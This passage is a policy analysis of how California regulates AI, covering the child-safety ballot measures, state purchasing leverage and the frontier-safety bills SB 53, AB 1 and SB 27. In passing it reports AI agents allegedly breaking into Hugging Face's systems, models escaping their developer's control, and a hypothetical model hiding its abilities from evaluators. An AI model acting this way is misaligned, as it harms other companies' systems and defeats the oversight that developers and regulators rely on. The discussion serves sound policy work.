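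CANI used its campaign website to ask Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people for money. OpenAI had filed a complaint with the campaign watchdog, alleging that CANI had broken lobbying law and hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

### From rival chatbot measures to a joint one

The child-safety initiatives began with Governor Newsom's veto of AB 1064. In October 2025, he signed SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell minors that they are talking to an AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the two bills as complementary. AB 1064 was the more restrictive one.

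Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, reused much of the vetoed bill's language in a ballot initiative, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The initiative would have kept some companion chatbots away from minors, banned smartphones during the school day and let children sue for harm.

OpenAI filed a rival measure on 5 December that mostly repeated SB 243. Each initiative had a clause that would void the other if both passed and it received more votes. A simple majority of the legislature could have amended Common Sense's measure, while amending OpenAI's would have required two-thirds. A victory for OpenAI could therefore have blocked the stricter proposal and made the existing rules harder to strengthen. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, accused Silicon Valley of trying to "freeze future efforts" at regulation,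 in a statement that ArcaMax carried.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author, but legally the measure was an amendment to OpenAI's initiative. The law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk submitted the amendment on 8 January, near the end of the 35-day window for changes.

The amended text required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and submit to independent audits. It also banned advertising targeted at children. It did not limit the training of a model or its release to adults.

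Common Sense dropped the smartphone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that it also dropped its broad right to sue. Under the joint text, people could still sue over violations of SB 243's existing duties, but only the Attorney General could enforce the new ones. The penalties were $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct.

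The joint measure would amend the Business and Professions Code, and the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels it an "initiative statute". CalMatters wrongly reported that it would amend the state constitution, and gave a higher signature requirement than the one for a statute, which applied here. Padilla's concern that the measure would be too hard to revise still had some force, because the joint text kept OpenAI's two-thirds rule for amendments.

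### Why the joint measure moved to the legislature

Other advocates for children objected to the deal's contents and to how Common Sense had made it. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups that had been working together on legislation. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that his group also criticized the definition of "severe harm", which covered significant physical injury from suicide attempts, self-harm or threats of violence, but not mental or emotional distress. Bennett also found the tactics puzzling, since advocates usually file a very strong initiative and then use it to bargain with lawmakers.

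Common Sense answered that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it. That left open the possibility of a bill, and OpenAI soon stopped pursuing the initiative. In a joint statement on 12 February, two days after the Attorney General issued the official title, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to proceed (Fairplay, 2026).

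OpenAI had dropped the campaign by mid-February but, unlike Oldham, apparently had not ended its petition. In March, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still asking OpenAI to "fully withdraw" it, according to EPIC (2026). The coalition argued that a company facing lawsuits from at least seven families over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations shouldn't write the rules for its own products. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* still listed the measure as cleared for signature gathering in early April. The open petition could have served OpenAI as a threat while lawmakers were writing their own bill.

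By late March, Common Sense was backing new legislation from Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, according to its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI Chatbots* (2026). Padilla's bill, SB 1119, passed the Senate 39–0. Gizmodo reported that late amendments narrowed when families could sue AI companies, but it couldn't establish whether OpenAI had influenced the amendments. OpenAI endorsed the bill shortly before it passed and linked it to the company's work on the joint initiative.

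Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, the law sets time limits for minors' use of chatbots and requires safety plans. A chatbot operator must also alert parents when its system detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if it fails to act. Common Sense and OpenAI thus got a law without paying for a ballot campaign, and their critics avoided the two-thirds rule.

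The next AI question on a California ballot might come from the legislature. In December 2026, a state lawmaker introduced a constitutional amendment to prohibit using AI to draft legislation, according to Focal News' *California Lawmaker Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI From Drafting Legislation* (2026). The amendment would go to voters only if two-thirds of each house approved it, and it would not restrict how companies develop AI.

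### What polls can and cannot predict

Supporters of AI regulation often cite its popularity. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense, said his organization's polling found overwhelming support among California voters of all parties for stronger protections for children, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. Without the question wording or sample size, this is weak evidence even about child safety. It is weaker still as evidence of support for a measure on frontier models, because a voter who wants chatbots to be safe for teenagers may have no opinion on whether a commission should delay a training run.

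A ballot measure that leads in early polls can still lose once an industry spends against it. California's Proposition 37 would have required labels on genetically modified food, and about 60% of voters supported it in a September 2012 poll. Opponents, funded mostly by food and pesticide companies, then spent about $45 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, and the measure lost in November with just under 49% of the vote.

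A more useful poll on an AI initiative would show voters the official title and the likely cost, and then the strongest arguments from both sides. Support that stayed well above 50% after that would be encouraging for the sponsors, though a poll can't reproduce the effect of months of advertising.

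## How much leverage does a state have as a buyer of AI?

A customer has leverage over a company when the company would lose more by refusing the customer's terms than by accepting them. California could probably get a frontier developer to answer a questionnaire, or to have a product tested before selling it to the state. But threatening to buy elsewhere is very unlikely to slow a developer's research, because California's purchases are tiny compared with the developer's revenue.

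### How a state buys AI

The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) lists several ways for a state department to buy a model. The department can add AI services to a cloud-computing contract, which the state already has with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It can order from an online marketplace of pre-approved services or use the state's software licensing program. It can also sign a contract with a developer or reseller after assessing the risks of the planned use.

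Since June 2026, the state has also negotiated central agreements that its departments, cities and counties can use. The first gave them Anthropic's Claude at half price, with free training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). OpenAI signed a similar agreement on 4 December. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agencies will pay half the normal price for usage, with no monthly fee per user and no minimum purchase.

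A lot of AI reaches the state through companies other than its developers. KQED's *A Kinder, Gentler DOGE?* describes three agreements from 2025. Accenture was to help the transportation department with OpenAI's models, running on Microsoft's cloud, and Deloitte was to do similar work with Google's Gemini. A smaller firm, SymSoft Solutions, had used Claude in a pilot for the tax department. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) points out that AI can also arrive when a department renews a contract for ordinary software and the supplier has added AI features. In that case, the department may not have chosen the AI developer.

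### Why it is hard to exclude a developer

The simplest way for California to stop buying from OpenAI would be to ban contracts with the company, but the transportation department could still use OpenAI's models through Accenture. The state's first generative AI pilots, in 2024, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). The contractors were consultants and software firms, so a ban on contracts with frontier developers would not have affected any of these pilots.

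A broader rule could exclude any product that contains an OpenAI model. Every software supplier would then have to find out which models it uses, including those in its subcontractors' products. A supplier may switch models when a cheaper one comes out, or send easy questions to one model and hard questions to another, so its statement could be out of date within months. Some models, such as Meta's Llama, can be downloaded by anyone. If a department runs Llama on its own machines, Meta may earn nothing from it, and a ban would hardly hurt the company.

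The state could go further and refuse all business with companies that train frontier models. But this would exclude Google and Microsoft, which hold two of its four main cloud contracts and supply a lot of office software. The state would almost certainly need exemptions for these products, many of which now contain the companies' own AI.

Congress faced a similar drafting problem in 2018, when it stopped federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The ban covers products in which the equipment is a "substantial or essential component". It also bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment themselves, and requires contractors to make a reasonable inquiry and report what they find. A state could borrow this structure, but it would be harder to enforce for AI than for equipment that stays on site and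 carries its maker's name, because a supplier can replace the model behind an online service overnight.

### What Executive Order N-5-26 does

Governor Newsom took a much milder approach in his contracting order of 30 March 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior", but it mostly orders state agencies to give advice. It gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new vendor certifications that the state "may" include in its contracting process.

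Under these certifications, a company would describe its policies for protecting the public and preventing misuse of its technology. The order lists three subjects: illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material; models with harmful bias; and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance. It doesn't mention the training of frontier models, dangerous capabilities or recursive self-improvement. The list is open-ended, so the departments could have added a question about catastrophic risk. But the order sets no minimum standard, so a company with weak safeguards might be able to comply by describing them honestly.

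The order's proposed bar on companies that unlawfully undermine privacy or civil liberties would require a court ruling against them, not just an accusation. California signed its agreement with OpenAI only weeks after its own attorney general sued the company, alleging that its AI agents attacked another company's systems and that it misled the public about its testing. Even if the state won that case, the ruling might not concern privacy or civil liberties.

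Another part of the order makes it easier to buy from a frontier developer. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, and the dispute led to litigation. Newsom told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal labels of this kind. If the officer finds one improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from the company. The label apparently played no part in the state's later negotiations with Anthropic. The state's technology chief said it "just didn't come up", according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

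Like any executive order, this one binds only state agencies, so it would affect companies only through later contract terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it "legally modest" in *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026). Another firm, Akin Gump, notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* that the order doesn't tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts, so these can continue. The next governor could also withdraw the order without asking the legislature.

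More than four months after the deadline, neither department appears to have published its recommendations, and no certification appears to be in force. The departments may have advised the governor privately, since the order didn't require them to publish anything. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets out the rules for the new central agreements. It tells the purchasing department to assess the risks of its own planned use but lists no certification by the vendor. The Next Web describes the Anthropic deal as a product of the March order, but the Department of Technology's rules trace these agreements to an earlier order on government efficiency.

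Newsom turned to regulation when he took up frontier safety in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the March order as a measure on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. It calls for changes to state law but adds no contracting conditions.

### Three designs for a contracting rule

A state that wanted to go beyond N-5-26 could set conditions on the product it buys or on the company's whole conduct, or it could ban certain companies. The legal risk generally grows the further a rule reaches beyond the product.

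Conditions on the product are the most ordinary kind. The state might require a chatbot to keep residents' data private, or ask for an outside security test. Frontier developers are less able than most companies to satisfy a demanding customer with a special version, because they usually sell the same underlying model to everyone. If California required an outside test for biological-weapons risk before it bought a model, other customers would benefit too. But the condition wouldn't apply to a model that the company kept for its own researchers, and it would come too late to affect training.

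A condition on the company's whole conduct could cover both. The state might buy only from developers that let independent evaluators into their laboratories, or that limit the computing power they spend on recursive self-improvement. The certifications in N-5-26 are a step in this direction, since they cover a company's policies as well as its products, but they require only an explanation. To enforce a real limit, the state would have to rely on outside evaluators or the company's word, because a purchasing officer can't see what happens inside a training run. Lying would carry some risk, since under California's False Claims Act, a contractor that makes false statements to get paid can owe three times the state's losses.

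A flat ban might name companies or describe them, for example as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This design gives a developer little reason to become safer, even though it looks like the toughest option. Careful and careless companies would both lose their contracts, and neither could win them back without leaving frontier development altogether. A ban that ends when the company meets a stated standard would create a better incentive. But it would amount to a condition on the company's conduct, and the state would have the same problem checking compliance as with other such conditions.

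### What California's business is worth

No reliable public figure exists for what California spends on AI, let alone on frontier developers. In April 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office criticized the governor's AI timeline as hasty, and CapRadio's *Newsom announces new AI agreements for government work* (2025) quotes a warning that the state didn't know the project's full scope and cost. The announcement of the Anthropic deal gives the discount but no total.

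The known amounts are small. The state paid each of its contractors $1 for the 2024 pilots. The California State University system, which makes its own purchases, agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million, or roughly $11 million a year, for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than 500,000 students and employees. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median value of a state AI contract at about $1 million, based on more than 600 contracts in a 2023 dataset, but those contracts cover many kinds of AI besides frontier models.

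If California spent $100 million a year with Anthropic, a generous estimate, it would be paying about $400 for each of the state's roughly 250,000 employees outside the universities. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. California would account for about 0.15% of that.

The assumption could be wrong by a lot without changing the conclusion. If the state spent ten times as much because its departments began running large numbers of AI agents, its share would still be 1.5%. A developer that stopped serving California would also lose less profit than revenue, because it would save the cost of running the models. If it was short of computing power, it could sell that capacity to someone who pays full price.

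A developer has to weigh these sums against the cost of complying. A questionnaire might take a few days of staff time, which is well worth $100 million in sales. An outside test might cost a few million dollars and still be worth it, especially if other customers wanted the results. But $100 million is only 0.6% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. If a pause in research delayed a new model and reduced a single quarter's sales by more than that, refusing would be cheaper, even before counting customers the developer might permanently lose to a rival.

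If California stopped buying from a developer, it would also lose its discounts and have to replace tools that its departments already use. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude for customer service, and the state's technology and emergency offices use it to find and fix flaws in state software. California's threat to leave becomes less believable as more of its work depends on a model. The OpenAI agreement has no minimum purchase, though, so the state could stop ordering without paying for unused services.

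The prices California negotiated are a small test of its bargaining power. Anthropic gave California 50% off, ten percentage points more than the discount Constantin reports it gives American governments. OpenAI's terms for California appear to be the same as those it had offered state, local and tribal governments across the country since September. California may have gotten better support or other benefits, but these prices don't suggest that either developer was desperate to keep it as a customer.

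### Can a small buyer still move a market?

Supporters of procurement rules reply that a state's influence doesn't depend on its own spending. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal newsletter, predicts that California's terms will probably affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. Other states might copy the terms, or companies might adopt them for all customers because using one set of terms is simpler.

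Several California cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly design. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) found that private developers in those cities became more likely to adopt the standard, even though the rules didn't apply to them, and that more local professionals trained in it. The study compared these cities with similar ones that had no such rule, so a general fashion for green building probably doesn't fully explain the effect. The cities had helped create a supply of architects and builders who knew how to meet the standard, which made it easier for private developers to meet it too.

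An AI testing rule could work similarly, since it would give outside evaluators steady business. A limit on training is different because few customers would pay extra for a model whose maker had agreed to a limit that put it behind competitors, whereas private building developers adopted LEED partly because tenants and buyers valued it.

California has also tried a purchasing ban aimed at companies' wider conduct. In late 2019, it announced that it would stop buying vehicles from carmakers that didn't recognize its authority to set emissions standards. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler had sided with the Trump administration against the state in court. California had bought about $59 million of vehicles from General Motors in the previous three years, or roughly 0.01% of the company's revenue. General Motors didn't leave the case until November 2020, about three weeks after Joe Biden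 won the presidential election. It became eligible for state purchases again in January 2022, after accepting California's authority. The ban may have encouraged the company to accept that authority, but the timing suggests that the election mattered much more.

Massachusetts had more success with a 1996 law that penalized companies doing business in Burma, then under military rule. Companies on the state's list could generally win a contract only if no acceptable rival bid came within 10% of theirs. Apple cited the law when it left Burma that year. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2000, but by then it had shown that a state's purchasing could change what some companies did abroad. It worked on Apple mainly because Burma was a tiny market, so the company lost almost nothing by leaving. Frontier developers would lose far more by giving up training new models.

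The closest precedent for AI is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, though the department is a far richer customer than California, and the department signed a deal with OpenAI instead. A federal judge later blocked the supply-chain label, so Anthropic never felt its full effect. Still, the case suggests that a developer may give up a very large customer over something it considers important, and that a competitor will be ready to replace it.

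Joint purchasing would put more money at stake. If every state spent as much per resident as in the $100 million example, the total would be about $870 million a year, or 1.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Universities and local governments would add to this. The National Association of State Procurement Officials already helps one state negotiate a contract that others can use. But other states would have to want California's conditions, and OpenAI's nationwide offer lets them get the same discount without those conditions.

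States have made little use of contract terms so far. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. A few shared clauses could therefore easily improve on current practice, though they would mostly govern how agencies use AI.

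Public pension funds could add pressure as shareholders, and some people hope that damage to a company's reputation would hurt it more than the lost money. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, found that pressure from legislatures and shareholders on companies operating in apartheid South Africa had little discernible effect on the companies' market value. Reputation might matter more for AI developers, which depend on public trust and on scarce researchers who could work elsewhere. But a state would send a confusing signal if it banned a developer while its own departments praised the developer's products.

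California's most promising use of its purchasing power is probably to require outside testing of the AI models it buys. By 1 May 2027, the state must publish criteria for independent organizations that will check AI systems for safety risks. If it then bought only models that one of these organizations had examined, developers would have a modest reason to cooperate, and the new organizations would have paying customers from the start.

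## What can a state do through ordinary laws and lawsuits?

California's legislature can pass a law in months, while an initiative filed now normally wouldn't reach voters until November 2028. The attorney general can also sue a developer under existing law. A ballot measure or procurement ban is therefore worth pursuing only if it can achieve something bills and lawsuits can't.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

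SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to keep the ability to shut their models down. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers would also have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

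SB 53 contains none of these duties. An earlier draft, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to a California Assembly analysis. That draft set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million, compared with $500 million in the final law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

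*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. It argues that acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. A disclosure law gives the state better information for its next decision. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because the state otherwise depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

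The disclosures concern particular kinds of catastrophe. AGORA's copy of the text lists a model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control. Recursive self-improvement is not on the list, although it could make any of these more likely.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company might still comply to protect its reputation, but the fine alone would not deter it from a profitable violation. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the attorney general does not appear to have collected any penalties under it yet. His office is monitoring developers' compliance, according to White.

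### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to replace most of the text with language modeled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

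The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. Developers must publish a safety plan and report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. SB 53 creates no such office and sends incident reports to an emergency agency with many other duties. Ziosi and colleagues note that Illinois has a similar framework. A developer can probably satisfy all three states with much the same paperwork.

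In both California and New York, legislators voted to forbid dangerous releases, and the governor removed the ban. This is a fairly good argument for initiatives, which a governor can't veto. The argument is weaker now than in 2025, because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has changed his mind about much of what he vetoed.

### The November report

Newsom's September 2026 order revived the idea of a "kill switch" like the one in SB 1047, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). State agencies then consulted the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official. Their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November.

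The report recommends independent testing, emergency shutdowns, a power to cap recursive self-improvement, baseline standards for all AI companies and verified plans for containing a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI described the proposal on recursive self-improvement as a ban. Unlike a ban, which would apply to every developer from the start, a power to cap has no effect until an official uses it.

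### AB 1: evaluators and emergency orders

Two of the bills introduced on 7 December would put most of the report into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rewrite SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, it would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks the law covers.

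AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe risks before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. This would largely close SB 53's gap on in-house use. The requirement combines disclosure with a short delay, because a developer can't start working with the new model until the assessment is done. But if the developer writes the assessment itself, it largely controls how long the assessment takes.

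AB 1 would require testing, which SB 53 does not. It would send evaluators into the large developers' offices. The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose a lenient one.

The strongest power in the bill would go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Newsweek reports that the office could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release. The state could then act on a bad test result without waiting for a trial. For example, it could halt a training run if an evaluator found that the model was hiding its abilities from its developer.

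Emergency orders are much less useful against a gradual danger. If each new model is slightly more capable than the last and passes its tests, no single release may look like an emergency, even if the industry as a whole is moving too fast for anyone to check its work.

### SB 27: limits on the speed of research

California State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would apply to "very large" frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories.

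These companies would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their computing among safety work, research and customers. The reports would include staff surveys on questions such as how much AI speeds up employees' work. If AI started to do most of a company's research, the company would have to disclose that within weeks.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes the bill's two main restrictions, which would both start on 1 April 2027. The first is a cap on the share of a company's computing it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

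Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing for research and the final law caps that share at 40%. Its research computing would fall by a third, and it could use the freed machines for customers or safety work. But if the company then increased its total computing by half, its research computing would return to the original level and still be within the cap. A cap on the share therefore slows a growing company only for a while, unless the state keeps lowering it. Focal News reports that the emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter, so it could keep lowering them.

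The other brake is a waiting period for in-house use. For a set time after a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) last changed, the developer could train, test and sell the model and use it for security, but could not use it to automate its own frontier research. The length of the wait is also blank. Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined legislation in November with a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, a developer could start selling a model on 1 May, the day it was finished, but could not use it to help design its successor until the end of July. Any further training would presumably restart the wait.

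Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to have the larger effect at first. The waiting period would matter more once AI could do nearly all the research by itself, because each generation of models would otherwise start building the next one immediately.

From July 2027, the emergency office could also impose other limits on the rate of progress and require developers to devote a minimum amount of computing to safety. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing even absolute limits on how capable models become. If he is right, SB 27 would let the state decide later how far to go, from requiring disclosure to nearly stopping AI progress.

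| Law or bill | Disclosure | Testing | Delay | Stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plans, incident reports | Yearly outside audit | None | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (in force) | Safety plans, risk summaries, incident reports | None required | None | None |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety plans, faster incident reports | None required | None | None |
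| AB 1 (proposed) | Expanded version of SB 53 | Evaluators assigned by the state | Risk assessment before internal use | Emergency orders against training, use or release |
| SB 27 (proposed) | Monthly reports | Independent checks on the reports | Research cap, waiting period | Possible limits on capabilities |
| SB 11 (proposed) | | | | Moratorium |

SB 11, the bluntest bill in the December package, would impose a moratorium that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI. Other bills introduced the same day would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

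### Weaknesses in SB 27

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they think companies could get around it.

Lifland and colleagues worry most that both of the bill's limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods improve quickly, so a new model below that threshold may be better at research than an older, larger one whose waiting period has ended. A developer could then do its research with small models and ignore both limits. It might even fall outside the bill, because only spending on models above the computing threshold counts toward the $1 billion spending threshold. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, which seems right. Any fixed computing threshold will eventually have this problem, but here it could undermine the bill within months.

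The waiting period has another gap. Since developers can sell a new model immediately, a startup could use it for AI research on the first day and sell the results back to the developer. Lawmakers could forbid such purchases, but they would have trouble defining which ideas came from which model.

Independent verification of the computing reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the state would have no power to audit the reports itself before then. The bill measures computing in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them, so a developer could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

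The fines could be much larger than under SB 53. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is blank too. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, 0.1% would be $68 million a day for each violation. Only the attorney general could seek these penalties, and there are no criminal penalties.

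Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain about a year if all goes well, an estimate they call quite optimistic. They also fear it will come too late. One member of the group has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that outperforms human AI researchers, only a month after the brakes would take effect. Many people would consider that forecast far too early, but the case for the bill's unusual speed depends on taking it seriously.

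### Can the bills take effect in time?

To take effect in April 2027, SB 27 would have to be an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. In a regular session, a committee normally can't hear a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, which for these bills is 7 January, and an ordinary statute passed that spring wouldn't take effect until 1 January 2028. Even an urgency statute might not work, because it can't change the duties of an office, and SB 27 gives the emergency office important new duties. A court would have to decide whether the restriction applied.

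Lawmakers could also pass a law in a special session. If it passed by a simple majority, it would take effect on the 91st day after the session ended, so a session that closed by 31 December 2026 could produce a law in force by 1 April 2027. The auditing nonprofit AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session after the November report, according to Newsroom America. But meeting the December deadline would leave lawmakers about three weeks to fill in the missing parts of a complicated bill, and companies could still try to suspend the law by referendum.

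If April is impossible, a date in January 2028 would still be ten months before the earliest regular vote on an initiative. Lawmakers could also correct a bad threshold the following year. But the bills lose their advantage over an initiative if lobbyists persuade lawmakers to remove the limits on developers before the final vote, as happened to the tougher provisions of SB 53.

### Who supports the bills

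Newsom wants the state to act but will leave office before either bill can finish the regular process. On 1 December, he told an audience in San Francisco that nobody had found the kill switch the industry had long promised. He proposed instead "an emergency brake that can throttle and then ultimately can slow down" (McCormick, 2026, *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reports that he planned an order to prepare state agencies for the new laws before they passed. Such an order could speed up hiring and planning but could not impose a cap.

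Xavier Becerra will probably be the governor who decides whether to sign AB 1 and SB 27, and he has been cautious. In his campaign platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, he promised firm guardrails where AI "operates beyond human oversight", but also a say for industry. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reports that in September he would not commit to two safety requirements Newsom had just proposed. After the November report, he said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". That clearly endorses outside testing, the main idea in AB 1. The statement does not commit him to limiting research, so he seems less certain to sign SB 27.

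Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills, together with Secure AI Project and the advocacy group Encode AI. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a coauthor of AB 1, which should help it pass the Assembly.

Early support inside the companies comes from individual employees, whose views don't commit their employers. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's Jason Wolfe as a supporter of both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that Google will back them. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, likes AB 1 but worries about capping a fraction of a company's computing. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has published a paper calling for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. Those proposals are compatible with the aims of SB 27 but are not an endorsement of the bill.

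The restrictions would fall on the biggest developers and exempt almost everyone else, so it is not very convincing to call them regulatory capture, as some critics do of AI regulation, meaning that big companies use rules to keep out small ones. A better complaint is that a cap on the research share would hurt a young laboratory with few customers more than Google, which uses a lot of its computing to serve the public. Once the laboratory had spent $1 billion on research, it might have to leave machines idle or find customers for them.

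Others argue that limits in California would let China take the lead. Newsom dismisses this, saying that China understands regulation. But China could regulate AI without slowing its research. A modest delay would do the United States little harm if it had a long lead, but a great deal if the two countries were nearly level. Opponents who favor a single national rule separately argue that Congress should make decisions that affect the whole country.

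### Suing developers under existing law

A state can sue a developer without passing a new statute. In mid-November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

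Attorneys general usually bring claims of this kind under California's Unfair Competition Law. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up if a judge counts each misled customer separately. More importantly, a judge can order a company to change its practices. If Bonta won, an order to monitor AI agents properly during tests would be a natural remedy. It would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably take note. A judge would be much less likely to halt frontier research in general, because the alleged wrong is careless testing, which the company can correct without stopping its research.

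On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups asked for far more when it sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That case is also at an early stage. If the groups won, they would halt development without needing legislators to act.

Private groups that sue to halt frontier AI development face serious obstacles. Since Proposition 64, a 2004 initiative, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, a condition that doesn't apply to the attorney general. Other legal theories also generally require some injury to the plaintiff, and a possible future catastrophe hasn't injured anyone yet. Before freezing development ahead of trial, a judge would have to weigh the groups' chance of winning against the harm to the companies, which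 could run to billions of dollars. Judges are also reluctant to decide a question of national technology policy while lawmakers are debating it. The suit may be more effective at making companies hand over internal documents, if it survives until discovery.

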